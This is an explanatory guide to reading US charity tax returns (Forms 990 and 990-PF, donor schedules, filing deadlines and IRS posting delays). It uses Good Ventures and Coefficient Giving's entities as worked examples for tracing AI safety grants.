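# What US charity tax filings reveal about AI safety grants

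## Which organisations must file, and what the filings make public

Most charities, foundations and other tax-exempt organisations in the United States file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. These returns are public, unlike those of individuals and ordinary companies, and many list the filer's grants by recipient. This makes them one of the few records of who pays for AI safety work that don't depend on what funders choose to announce. AI safety work here means research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

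The main funders publish a good deal about their grants. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its searchable database lists each grant's recipient, amount, date and subject, and Good Ventures has also listed grants on its own site. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors on grants, posts recipients and amounts after each funding round. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge advise wealthy donors, and they publish more about their pooled funds than about their clients' private gifts. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, publishes a list of its grants, with some recipients anonymous. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI,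 announces programmes and grants in posts on its website.

What required reporting adds to these voluntary disclosures, and whether it contradicts any of them, depends largely on the giver's legal form. US law sets very different reporting rules for foundations, charities, advocacy groups and private companies.

### Kinds of organisation and their returns

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charitable, educational and scientific organisations, each of which is either a private foundation or a public charity. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, a private foundation is any 501(c)(3) organisation that does not fit one of the categories in section 509(a): churches, hospitals, schools, organisations with broad public support, "supporting organisations" attached to other charities, and bodies that test for public safety. One person, family or company usually funds a private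 foundation. Organisations that fit the section 509(a) categories are public charities, including universities, most research nonprofits and the large charities that hold accounts for donors.

Private foundations file Form 990-PF regardless of size, according to the IRS filing chart. This includes private operating foundations, which spend their money mainly on their own programmes instead of on grants, so some filers can be research institutes.

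For public charities the return depends on size. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) set the thresholds:

- A charity with gross receipts of $200,000 or more in the year, or assets of $500,000 or more at the end of it, files the full Form 990.
- A charity below both figures can file the shorter Form 990-EZ.
- A charity whose receipts are normally $50,000 or less can send Form 990-N, a brief electronic notice with no list of grants.

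Only the full form includes Schedule I, which lists grants to US recipients, and Schedule F, which covers activity abroad. If sponsors of donor-advised funds have to file an annual return, they can't use the short form.

A public charity can also become a private foundation. If its status depends on public support, then after its first five years it must keep passing a test of how widely that support is spread. If it fails, it must file Form 990-PF and tick a box marking the return as the first from a former public charity. A research group that relies on one donor could therefore disclose much more about that donor than it did the year before.

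The IRS does not require returns from churches, governmental units, or state institutions whose income the tax code excludes from tax. These state institutions can include state universities, so a grant to an AI lab at one of them may appear only on the giver's return.

A 501(c)(4) organisation is a tax-exempt advocacy group that may lobby without the limits that bind charities. It files the same Form 990 as a charity, under the same size thresholds, and attaches the same grant schedules. Its treatment of donors is quite different, as the inspection rule below shows.

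Whether a limited liability company (LLC) appears in a public return depends on who owns it. If a charity is the sole owner, the tax code normally treats the LLC as a branch of the charity, and the IRS tells the charity to report the LLC's income, spending and activities as its own, unless the LLC chooses separate tax treatment or claims exemption in its own name. If a private individual owns the LLC and it has no exemption, it files no Form 990 of any kind, and its tax affairs fall under the general confidentiality rule in section 6103 of the code. A 1997 IRS text describes the publicity rule for exempt organisations as a specific exception to that section, but the exception does not cover such an LLC, so no public return lists the grants a billionaire makes through one.

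An organisation may not file a consolidated Form 990 with another body that has its own employer identification number (EIN), except in a few cases such as group returns for local chapters. A funder with a foundation, a public charity and an advocacy arm therefore files three returns, possibly under three names.

### The public-inspection rule

Section 6104 of the Internal Revenue Code requires both the IRS and the organisation to make annual returns available to the public. The IRS must release the returns that organisations have to file electronically "as soon as practicable" and in machine-readable form. The organisation must let any individual inspect its return at its main office during business hours. It must also give a copy immediately to anyone who asks in person, and within 30 days to anyone who asks in writing. It may charge only a reasonable fee for copying and postage. An organisation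 that has made its return widely available, for instance by posting an exact copy online, can direct people there instead of sending copies.

An organisation must itself make each return available for three years. Under the statute, that period starts at the filing deadline, including any extension, but the IRS starts it at the actual filing date if that is later. The part of section 6104 that binds the IRS has no such limit, so older returns remain public after the organisation stops providing them. The organisation's application for tax exemption and its supporting papers are also open to inspection.

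A large funder could easily afford the fines. Someone who fails to provide a return owes $25 a day, up to $13,000 per return, and a wilful refusal adds $5,000. The IRS charges a foundation that files late or omits information the same daily rate, or $130 a day if its gross receipts exceed $1,309,500, up to $65,000 or 5% of gross receipts, whichever is less. An organisation that files no return for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption.

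The filings generally do not make donors' names public. Section 6104 does not authorise the IRS to disclose the name or address of any contributor to an exempt organisation, or require the organisation to do so, unless it is a private foundation or a section 527 political organisation. A charity may still thank its donors by name on its website, and many do.

In practice the exception works through Schedule B, the list of large contributors that accompanies a return. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) create three levels of secrecy:

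- A private foundation reports the names, and the public can read them.
- A public charity reports the names to the IRS. The public can see the amounts, though the charity may also hold back any other detail that clearly identifies a contributor.
- A 501(c)(4) organisation writes "N/A" where the name would go, under a rule change of 2020. It must keep the names in its own records and hand them to the IRS on request.

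Even the donor list that a charity sends to the IRS is incomplete. The usual threshold for listing a donor is $5,000 in a year. A charity that passes the main public-support test, which requires about a third of its support to come from the public, lists only donors who gave more than $5,000 and more than 2% of its total contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity with $700,000 in contributions has a threshold of $14,000, so it doesn't list a donor who gave $11,000. For a charity that raises $50 million, the threshold is $1 million.

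The amounts can still help identify unnamed donors. If a research charity's public Schedule B shows an unnamed gift of $2,350,000, and a foundation's return for the same period lists a grant of the same amount to that charity, that is good evidence that both entries record one payment. A match on a round figure such as $1,000,000 would be much weaker evidence, since several donors might have given that amount.

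### What the public can see of each grant

Money for AI safety often passes through an intermediary before it reaches the people who do the work, and three kinds come up constantly.

A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up legal ownership of the money but can recommend grants from the account. The charity, called the DAF sponsor, is the legal grantmaker and reports the grants on its return.

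A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers money for a project with no tax-exempt status of its own. Donors to the project pay the sponsor, so their records usually list the sponsor instead of the project.

A regranting fund takes in donations and makes its own grants from them. It may be a separate legal entity with its own return, or a programme inside a larger charity whose return mixes the fund's grants with everything else.

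The table shows what a reader can learn from the giver's filings. For charities and advocacy groups, it covers only those large enough to file the full Form 990.

| Giver | Recipient's name | Amount | Purpose | Date | Original donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes, for every grant | Yes | Yes, often in a few words | Tax year only, except for some grants to recipients other than public charities | Yes, for contributors of $5,000 or more to the foundation |
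| Public charity | Yes for US organisations that received more than $5,000 in the year; no for foreign recipients and individuals | Yearly total for each organisation; combined totals for individuals | Yes, often in a few words | Tax year only | No |
| Donor using a DAF | Yes, on the sponsor's return, with the same gaps as for a public charity | Yearly total from all the sponsor's accounts together | Yes, often in a few words | Tax year only | No |
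| Fiscal sponsor | No for a project inside the sponsor; otherwise as for a public charity | No separate grant entry for an inside project | No separate grant entry for an inside project | Tax year only | No |
| Regranting fund at a public charity | Yes for US organisations above $5,000, sometimes mixed with the host charity's other grants | Yearly total for each organisation | Yes, often in a few words | Tax year only | No |
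| 501(c)(4) organisation | Yes for US organisations above $5,000 | Yearly total for each organisation | Yes, often in a few words | Tax year only | No, and the IRS gets no names unless it asks |
| LLC with a private owner | No | No | No | No | No |
| Individual giving directly | No | No | No | No | No |

For the last two rows, the recipient's filing can supply some of the missing information. If the recipient is a private foundation, its Schedule B identifies the contributor, although that may be a trust or company rather than the person behind it. If the recipient is a public charity, the public may see the amount but not the contributor's name.

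The grant lists in these returns don't give the day or month of a grant. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity to list each recipient's legal name, address, EIN, total for the year and purpose, so three grants to one organisation in March, June and November appear as a single figure. Private foundations do give dates for some grants, in an attachment. A foundation that funds a company, an advocacy group or another recipient that isn't a public charity often has to monitor how the money is spent, which is called expenditure responsibility. For such grants, the IRS's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* (2025) requires a statement under section 53.4945-5(d) of the tax regulations, which includes the date of the grant. A funder's own database is usually a better source for dates, and it is available sooner,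 since a return can appear long after the grant was paid.

US public charities do not name foreign grant recipients in their filings, which matters a good deal in AI safety because several well-known research groups are British. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) tell filers to leave the columns for a foreign organisation's name and EIN empty and to report the region, purpose and amount. An annotated copy of the IRS's later form, *Statement of Activities Outside the United States* (2024), also has fields for region, purpose and cash amount but none for the name. The United Kingdom falls under "Europe (Including Iceland and Greenland)", so a public charity's grant to an institute in Oxford looks much like one to a group in Berlin. A private foundation making the same grant would have to name the institute.

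The purpose column is the least informative of the public columns. The IRS does not accept "charitable" or "scientific" alone, but it gives "general support" as an example of a sufficiently specific description. The forms also have no category for AI safety. A reader can identify an AI safety grant from the recipient's name if the recipient works on nothing else. But "general support" for a university or a broad policy institute could fund AI safety work or almost anything else, and the funder's published description may be the only way to tell.

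These rules come from the 2025 editions of Form 990 and Form 990-PF and the December 2024 revisions of the schedules, except for Schedule F's instructions. The rules change over time. For example, a draft of the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026) adds a reporting rule for contributions to Trump accounts, the new savings accounts for children, from tax year 2026. The IRS's *Forms, instructions and publications* page lists each document's revision and posting dates. An older return follows the edition in force for its year, which matters particularly when reading a 501(c)(4) organisation's Schedule B from before the 2020 change.

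## Matching a funder to its legal entities and finding the returns

A funder's public name often differs from the name on its returns. Coefficient Giving, the main example in AI safety, consists of several legal entities, and a major public database lists its advocacy fund under the old name, Open Philanthropy.

### The entities behind Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy's *Governance* describes the group's structure under the old names, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes it under the current ones. The table below matches the entities by their roles on the two pages. The sizes of the first three come from Nonprofit Explorer, a free database run by the newsroom ProPublica, in the entries *Good Ventures Foundation*, *Open Philanthropy* and *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*.

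| Older name | Current name | EIN | Annual return | Latest size found | Makes grants now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Unchanged | 46-1008520 | Form 990-PF, year to June | Assets $7.94 billion, expenses $377 million (year to June 2024) | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving Research | 81-0737472 | Form 990, calendar year | Assets $21.6 million, expenses $7.3 million (2024) | No |
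| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Coefficient Giving Action Fund | 81-2644663 | Form 990, calendar year | Assets $41.2 million, expenses $58.6 million (2024) | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy Advisors | Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc | 99-2255770 | Form 990 | Assets $91.8 million (year unclear) | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy LLC | Coefficient Giving LLC | Not found | None of its own, unless it claims exemption | Not public | No |

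An easy mistake is to search for "Open Philanthropy" and look only at the charity of that name. That charity is a research organisation, and two thirds of its 2024 spending went on salaries. Good Ventures spends about fifty times as much, but has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient Giving's recommendations.

The Action Fund, the group's 501(c)(4) organisation, received $79.3 million in contributions in 2024. Good Ventures reported no transfers to such organisations in the year to June 2023, so its return for that year would not reveal the Action Fund's grants, even indirectly.

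The figures for the fourth entity are less certain. Granted AI, a grant-search site, lists the entity's assets and names the Gates Foundation as a donor. InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Advisors* lists the same EIN. The charity houses funds that pool money from several donors, such as the Lead Exposure Action Fund, so its grants do not come only from Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

The LLC employs the people who investigate and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving does not state on its structure page who owns the LLC, and ownership normally determines whether a charity's return covers the LLC's spending. Good Ventures reported on its return that it paid $14,374,000 for "grant administration" to Philanthropic Services Corp, a company at the foundation's address. Neither structure page mentions this company, and the payment alone does not show how the company relates to the LLC.

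### From a public name to a return

The same steps work for other funders:

1. Find the legal names on the funder's governance or donation page and search for each one, including former names. Check the city, officers and size before accepting a match. Then search by EIN, since an organisation normally keeps its number when it changes its name.
2. Open the latest return and follow the related organisations. On Form 990-PF these are in Part XVI, where Good Ventures names the Action Fund as a 501(c)(4) under "common control". That part covers only organisations outside section 501(c)(3), so it doesn't lead to the two public charities. Form 990 has a fuller list in Schedule R, which gives EINs and includes LLCs that the filer wholly owns.
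3. Compare the officers. Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz, Divesh Makan and Tom Van Loben Sels appear on the returns of Good Ventures, the research charity and the Action Fund. A shared address is weaker evidence. Good Ventures' address, 314 Lytton Avenue in Palo Alto, is also that of Apercen Partners LLC, which keeps its books, so two entities there might only share a bookkeeper.
4. Download the full return for each EIN and year. Check the name, EIN, start and end dates, and the "amended return" box on the first page.

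The third step can also turn up entities that aren't listed on a funder's website. But shared officers don't prove common control, because professional advisers and trustees often serve several unrelated clients.

### Where to get the documents

Four sources cover most needs. Candid, the nonprofit that runs GuideStar, is the only one of them that is neither the IRS nor ProPublica.

| Source | Best use | Main gaps |
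|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Exempt Organization Search | Confirming a legal name, EIN and exempt status, and viewing returns | One organisation at a time; fewer old returns; no search across grant lists |
| IRS bulk data | Searching many returns by program | Complete machine-readable data only for returns filed electronically |
| ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer | Seeing an organisation's history and downloading its returns | Some documents missing; amended returns may not appear; no filers of the brief Form 990-N |
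| Candid (GuideStar) | A second place to look for a PDF | Many search tools need an account or subscription |

ProPublica takes its returns from the IRS, so a return missing from one is often missing from the other. Its entry for the Open Philanthropy charity has financial totals for 2020 but no return, because the IRS had supplied only the figures. The totals show that the charity spent $2.3 million that year, but not whether it made any grants. Nonprofit Explorer's charts also flag years with missing data on some organisations' pages. A reader who can't find a return in one source can try the others and then ask the organisation, which must supply recent returns on request.

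Adding up grants from both an original return and its amendment can count the same money twice, because two documents for one year are usually two versions of the same accounts. ProPublica flags years with multiple filings and warns that duplicate download links may indicate an amendment or resubmission. It is normally best to use the later version, after checking what changed.

The IRS's object number for each electronic return can help put versions in order, because the first four digits seem to give the year of submission and the sixth to eighth digits the day of that year. Nonprofit Explorer's copy of the Waverley Street Foundation's return has the number 202303139349100845 and a submission date of 9 November 2023, the 313th day of the year. In the number of Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023, the sixth to eighth digits are 136, and the foundation signed that return on 15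 May 2024, the 136th day of the year. The number is a useful clue when a site gives no submission date, though two matches don't prove a general rule.

The bulk files are the best way to find funders nobody has thought to look up. They contain complete returns in XML, a format that labels each field, so a program can search every electronic filer's grant list for one research group. Files released before October 2021 are also on Amazon Web Services, and bulk PDFs from the IRS go back to 2017. For small jobs, ProPublica offers a programming interface to the data behind its site.

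A search of foundations' returns has to rely on recipients' names, because the grant list on Form 990-PF does not ask for their EINs. A recipient's name can vary even within one return. Good Ventures, for example, lists one grant to the "President and Fellows of Harvard College" and another to the "Presidents and Fellows".

### One return, three different years

The year on an IRS form is the one in which the fiscal year began, so Good Ventures' return for July 2022 to June 2023 is on a 2022 form. ProPublica lists that return under the year ending June 2023, and Candid puts 2023 in the file name. Candid does the same for the Public Welfare Foundation's 2022 form, which covers the year to September 2023.

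Grant-search sites add to the confusion by giving the same grants different years. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation* labels them 2023, and GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists them under 2024. Lucido's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives 2022 as the "filing year", although the foundation signed the return in May 2024. Someone who combined Grantable's 2023 list with GrantExec's 2024 list would count one year's giving twice and could easily mistake it for two years of steady support.

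The end date and total assets identify a return more reliably than the year on its label. Good Ventures had assets of $5,863,998,880 at the end of June 2023, so a page with that figure covers the fiscal year that ended then, even if the page is labeled with a different year.

The same check helps date a newer return. Kindora, a site for fundraisers, shows Good Ventures grants from "fiscal year 2026". It also dates a $32,096,856 grant to the Malaria Consortium to 2023. GrantExec's row for 2023 has a largest grant of the same size, and the total assets in that row match those ProPublica gives for June 2022. Both sites therefore seem to label a fiscal year with the calendar year after the one in which it ends, which would make Kindora's "2026" the year to June 2025. Kindora also shows an unlabelled figure of $10.1 billion, probably the foundation's assets. Kindora's page is a good reason to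 look for the newer return, but it can't replace the return itself.

### Why grant-search sites are only leads

GrantExec lists Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Berkeley, California, while the return lists Georgetown in Washington, DC, and MIT in Cambridge. GrantExec also places one of two grants to the Center for AI Safety in "Palto Alto". The return gives San Francisco for the Center for AI Safety and uses the misspelled "Palto Alto" for a different recipient, Convergent Research. GrantExec probably matched recipients with addresses from the wrong rows.

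The error also affects GrantExec's geographic totals. They show $13.4 million going to Washington, DC, which is less than the $17.9 million grant to Georgetown alone.

GrantExec's total for all grants is wrong for a different reason. It counts 262 grants worth $312,445,686, but the foundation paid out $320,936,992. The $8,491,306 difference is the return's 202 grants to individuals, which GrantExec leaves out. These include scholarships from Good Ventures' AI Fellows programme, so anyone using GrantExec to study support for young AI researchers would miss them.

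Sites that do include individuals can get their locations wrong, because the return gives the foundation's own Palo Alto address for every individual, wherever that person lives. Granted AI counts 476 of 887 grants as going to "California-based organizations", and these addresses probably account for much of that figure.

Other errors are easier to spot:

- Lucido shows total expenses of $0 for a year in which the return has $423.4 million.
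- GiveRadar's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives revenue of $3.9 billion for fiscal 2024, while ProPublica has $1.51 billion. It also has no returns for 2016 to 2018, which ProPublica does have.
- Grantable's "top 10 recipients" for 2024 all begin with a digit or a letter from A to D, which suggests that it ranked only the start of an alphabetical list.

These sites are still useful for finding possible grants and newly available returns. But a claim about who funded whom should be based on the return itself, because a reader who saw only the site would miss several of these errors.

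### Checking extracted text against the printed total

Even with the right return, extracting text from the PDF can produce wrong figures. Form 990-PF has a separate list of grants that the foundation has approved but not yet paid. In text extracted from GuideStar's PDF of the Good Ventures return, this list ends with its printed total of $134,734,105. Most of the list then appears again, starting from a page break partway through one recipient's address and ending with the same total.

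The first run of rows adds up exactly to the printed total. The repeated rows would add another $127,692,499, so a program that summed everything would get $262,426,604, almost double the true amount. It would also double-count five future payments, totaling $23,833,333, to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The same text contains the foundation's schedule of corporate bonds three times.

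Deleting every duplicate row would create a new error, because some identical rows are separate entries. The list of grants paid has two rows of $204,119 to the Federation of American Scientists with the same purpose, and matching pairs of $110,264 to Stanford and $110,000 to Berkeley. The list reaches its printed total of $320,936,992 only if both rows in each pair count. Removing one row from each pair would leave the list $424,383 short. A program should therefore add up each list separately and compare the result with the total on the form before removing anything. If the IRS has released the return as XML, that version avoids the page-break problem, but the program should check its totals the same way.

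## How long after a grant the filing appears

A grant may appear in a public return within about six months of the payment, or only after more than two years. After its fiscal year ends, the payer has four and a half months to file, or ten and a half with an extension. The IRS has then taken from about two months to more than a year to post the return.

### Deadlines and extensions

Forms 990, 990-EZ and 990-PF are due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the accounting period ends, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. A filer whose year ends in December has until 15 May, and one whose year ends in June has until 15 November. If the 15th falls on a weekend or holiday, the deadline moves to the next business day. For the year to June 2025, the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates* lists a normal deadline of 17 November 2025 and an extended deadline of 15 May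 2026.

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8868* (2026), a filer automatically gets six more months to file if it submits a completed request and pays any tax it owes by the normal deadline. It can extend each return only once, so a filer that follows the rules files no later than ten and a half months after its year ends, which is 22 and a half months after the earliest payments in the return.

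The extension gives no extra time to pay tax, so a foundation may have to send money with its request. Form 990-PF has a separate line for that payment, so the return can show whether the foundation asked for more time. The Good Ventures Foundation reported $15.5 million on that line of its *Form 990-PF* for July 2022 to June 2023 and signed the return on 15 May 2024, the last day of the extension.

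The delay is easy to calculate for grants in the return's dated schedule. Good Ventures signed the return more than 22 months after its 5 July 2022 grant to the animal welfare group Compassion in World Farming, almost 18 months after a $257,049 grant to Modulo Research for work on safe AI, and ten and a half months after a 28 June 2023 grant to a company called SJS. Wherever the schedule lists payments separately, the grant date matches the first payment, so these dates are probably when the money went out.

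The return also shows that, at the end of June 2023, Good Ventures had approved another $188,556 for Modulo but not yet paid it. Anyone who read the return in 2024 could learn of that instalment about a year before the next return was due, and that return was the first that could list it as paid.

### How long the IRS takes to post a return

The IRS releases electronic returns in batches on its bulk-data page and describes the files as updated monthly. In February 2026, the newest return data there dated from 17 December 2025. By July 2026, the IRS listed at least one batch for every month from January 2023 to May 2026, including four for November 2025, when extensions ran out for calendar-year filers.

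A batch's label doesn't prove when it went online, though. The list has no gap in 2025, even though the download page was out of service for about a month early that year, according to the Aspen Institute's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025), a letter to the IRS from organisations and researchers who use the data. A monthly schedule also doesn't show how long any one return takes to appear.

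Good Ventures' own filing history is more useful. Cause IQ, a commercial database of nonprofits, records the date it adds each return, and a stored copy of ProPublica's page gives an upper limit on when a more recent return appeared.

| Good Ventures' year to | Extended deadline | Public copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 17 May 2021 | Cause IQ, 8 June 2022 | Almost 13 months |
| June 2021 | 16 May 2022 | Cause IQ, 9 August 2023 | Almost 15 months |
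| June 2022 | 15 May 2023 | Cause IQ, 9 July 2023 | 8 weeks |
| June 2024 | 15 May 2025 | ProPublica, by 24 August 2025 | At most 14 weeks |

The gaps in the table start at the extended deadline, so if the foundation filed before then in any of these years, its return took longer to appear than the table shows. The gaps also include any time the two sites took to process the files.

The two long gaps fall between 2020 and 2023, a period in which the Aspen Institute counts almost three years of significant delays in posting returns. The backlog ended with a release of more than 900,000 returns, which ProPublica added to its database in 2023. Cause IQ got the return for the year ending June 2022 a month before the one for the year ending June 2021, so a site that has a funder's newest return may still lack an older one.

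Some published estimates are much longer than 14 weeks. Uchida (2026), in *Who funds your nonprofit?*, an article for Candid, writes that the IRS takes up to two years to publish filings. An earlier Candid article by Koob (2021), *Where are the 2019 (and 2020) 990s?*, may explain that figure. It says that receiving *all* the returns for a given year can take two years because of different fiscal years, extensions and IRS processing. Most of that time can pass before the last filers submit their returns. Candid's recent counts are consistent with this. In January 2026 it had just under 100,000 returns for 2025, while its chart shows about 600,000 for 2024, not far below the usual total of nearly 700,000.

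I expect a return to be public two to four months after filing in a normal year. That is faster than in 2012, when Newman Library (2012) cited a Foundation Center estimate of five to seven months. The Foundation Center later became part of Candid.

According to the library, it is also possible to predict when a funder will file its next return from the dates the IRS received earlier ones, since many funders file at the same point each year. For electronic returns, the signature date also works.

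Even a return posted online may lack its grant list. The Aspen Institute reports that Candid found more than 2,000 returns for fiscal years 2019 to 2024 whose electronic files had only some of the filer's grants or none. Some of these files have a single entry such as "See attachment" where the list should be. The PDF sometimes has the missing pages, but in many cases it doesn't, or the IRS hasn't posted it yet.

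A reader who can't wait can ask the filer for a copy. Candid's *Where can I find an organization's Form 990 or 990-PF?* also suggests state charity regulators, some of which put returns online. Good Ventures, for instance, reports sending its return to California's attorney general. A request to the IRS generally takes four to six weeks.

### What should be visible in December 2026

The table applies these delays to filers with the two fiscal years that matter most here. The last column allows 14 weeks for posting after the extended deadline.

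| Fiscal year ends in | Latest year that should be public | Newer year that may be public | Deadlines for a grant paid in early December 2026 | Public by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026, if the filer took no extension | 15 November 2027, or 15 May 2028 with an extension | August 2028 |
| December | January to December 2024 | January to December 2025, most likely if the filer took no extension | 17 May 2027, or 15 November 2027 with an extension | February 2028 |

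Extended 2025 returns for calendar-year filers were due on 16 November 2026, according to *Understanding Form 990-PF*, a guide from the filing service Tax990. Many of them will probably become public between January and March 2027.

The dates in the last column are estimates, not legal limits. A filer can miss its deadline, and another backlog like the one that delayed Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2021 would move the August 2028 estimate to August 2029. If a calendar-year filer pays a grant in early January 2027 instead of December 2026, the grant goes into the next return, whose extended deadline is November 2028.

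A funder may therefore be filing on time even when its newest available return is old. In January 2026, the newest Good Ventures return on ProPublica covered the year ending June 2024, and the foundation still had four months to file the next one.

### Money that passes through two filers

When a grant goes through an intermediary, the original grant and the regrants appear on different returns. Suppose a foundation with a June fiscal year gives $2 million to a regranting fund that uses the calendar year. The fund gives $500,000 to a research group and, three months later, $1 million to a policy institute. Both filers file at the end of the full extension, and each return becomes public 14 weeks later.

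| Invented payment | Date paid | Payer's fiscal year | Extended deadline | Public by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation to fund, $2 million | 15 July 2024 | To June 2025 | 15 May 2026 | 21 August 2026 |
| Fund to research group, $500,000 | 10 December 2024 | To December 2024 | 17 November 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
| Fund to policy institute, $1 million | 3 March 2025 | To December 2025 | 16 November 2026 | 22 February 2027 |

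The research group's grant becomes public six months before the foundation's payment to the fund does. In spring 2026, a reader could see that the fund had supported the group, but not that the foundation had paid into the fund.

By December 2026 the same reader would see $2 million going into the fund and only $500,000 coming out. The fund would appear to still hold three quarters of the money, although it had paid the policy institute 21 months earlier. The full chain of payments becomes visible in February 2027, 31 months after the foundation's payment.

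The total delay is the time the fund holds the money (seven and a half months for the institute's grant) plus the delay on the fund's return (almost 24 months), unless the foundation's return comes out later and sets the date instead. Adding the foundation's filing delay as well would overstate the total, because the two filing delays overlap. Each further intermediary can add another holding period, and some hold money for years.

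### Funders' own posts, and when the delay matters

Funders who publish their grants voluntarily have no deadline, but they can easily publish sooner than the IRS. In May 2021, Koob reported that Candid already had data on more than 125,000 grants for 2020 and 2021, mostly from sources other than the IRS, but had received only about half of the returns it expected for 2019. The pandemic backlog made this gap larger than usual.

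If a funder takes the full filing extension, as Good Ventures did, any grant it posts within ten months of payment will be public before its tax return is due. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could take most of a year to post its grants and they would still be public before a return on that schedule was due.

The date beside a grant in a database is usually the award date, not the day the entry went online, so it isn't enough to measure a particular funder's delay. Archived copies of the page can narrow down when the entry appeared, to some time between the last copy without it and the first copy with it.

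The filings are usually too old for a donor choosing where to give in December 2026. The latest Good Ventures return that should be public covers payments only through June 2025, so the next 17 months are missing. A research group could have lost its largest funder in that time, or doubled its budget. Uchida gives the example of a food bank whose 2020 filing lists a one-off grant from a grocery chain, which leads some donors to assume the chain still supports it. A donor would do better to ask the group for its current budget and committed funding, and to check the funders' own databases.

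The filings are much more useful for questions about the past. Koob argues that old returns still matter because they are comprehensive, and because several years of complete data give some context for newer grants. A reader can use the returns to check whether a funder paid what it announced, or to find grants it never announced.

A grant's absence from the public returns is informative only once the return for the year of payment is public. If a research group says that Good Ventures paid it in October 2025, the payment belongs in the return for the year to June 2026, which the foundation can file as late as 17 May 2027. Its absence in December 2026 is therefore no reason to doubt the group. A payment reported for October 2023 should be in the return for the year to June 2024, which has been public since at least August 2025, so its absence would need an explanation, such as payment through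 a fiscal sponsor.

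## Reading a private foundation's return

Form 990-PF is 13 pages before attachments, and the list of grants begins on page 11. A reader interested in AI safety can start with that list, then check a few other parts of the return for money and connections it omits. The Good Ventures Foundation's return for July 2022 to June 2023 is a useful example because it includes foreign grantees, payments to companies, scholarships and large holdings of AI-related shares. The part numbers below come from the 2022 form and can change from year to year, so it is safer to search for a part's heading.

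### Three figures for one year's grants

Good Ventures reported three different totals for its grants:

| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $369,384,206 | Part I, line 25, column (a) | Grants recorded as expenses in the year, including some not yet paid |
| $320,936,992 | Part I, line 25, column (d), and Part XIV, line 3a | Cash sent out in the year, including instalments of older grants |
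| $134,734,105 | Part XIV, line 3b | Grants approved but not yet paid |

The first two columns differ because of accounting rules. Under generally accepted accounting principles, a foundation records a grant as an expense when it approves the grant unconditionally, according to Buell Foundation's *2025 Financial Position and Change in Net Assets* (2026). For its own tax return, Buell records a grant only when it pays it, so the two columns should be about the same. On Good Ventures' return, they are $48 million apart.

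The expensed and cash totals can differ for a single grantee. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid $257,049 to Modulo Research, a British company, and approved another $188,556 for later payment. If that approval was unconditional, the expensed total includes the full $445,605. The cash total includes only the first payment, and the second belongs in a later return's cash total.

The cash figure is usually the right measure of how much a foundation gave in a year. The expensed figure is 15% higher here, and Granted AI wrongly describes it as "grants paid". The same site says the foundation's grantmaking grew from $90,490 to $423.4 million, but both numbers are total expenses, which include taxes and fees. ProPublica shows zero charitable disbursements for the year in which expenses were $90,490.

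A fourth figure on ProPublica's page, "Charitable disbursements", can cause confusion. It combines cash grants with administrative costs, which were $16.7 million of the $337.7 million total for the year to June 2023.

Adding the list of future payments to the cash total would give $455.7 million, but much of the money on that list would be counted again in the next year's cash total. For example, the June 2023 list includes $79,000 for Anima, a Danish animal welfare group, and Grantable shows a payment to Anima of the same amount, for the same purpose, in the following year.

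An approved grant can also change before the foundation pays it. The largest entry on the list, $36 million, was for a programme at the US Agency for International Development. The government shut the agency down in 2025, so some of that money probably never reached it.

The list may not include every unpaid grant either. Good Ventures' balance sheet showed $188.2 million in unpaid grants at the end of the year, $53.5 million more than the list. This is probably because the list covers only grants approved that year, while the balance sheet also includes older promises. To estimate a group's future funding, a reader should therefore check the lists from several earlier years and subtract what the foundation has since paid.

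### What the grant list gives

The list of payments has 464 entries, each with the recipient's name, address, status, purpose and amount. These are some of the entries that bear on AI safety, with several payments to one recipient added together where the purpose is the same:

| Recipient | Status | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation | PC | General support | $26,666,667 in four payments |
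| Georgetown University | PC | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $17,890,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | PC | General support | $9,185,729 in two payments |
| Redwood Research | PC | Running a co-working space | $3,000,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | GOV | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $2,123,236 |
| Alignment Research Center | PC | Research related to AI alignment | $1,250,000 |
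| AI Safety Support Ltd (Australia) | PC | Alignment theory research | $979,080 |
| Modulo Research Ltd (Britain) | NC | Sharing research and advancing safe AI | $257,049 |

In the status column, PC means a public charity, PF a private foundation, GOV a government body, I an individual, and NC an organisation that isn't a charity under US rules. A foreign group can be listed as PC, as AI Safety Support is, because a US foundation may treat it as equivalent to a public charity after checking its documents.

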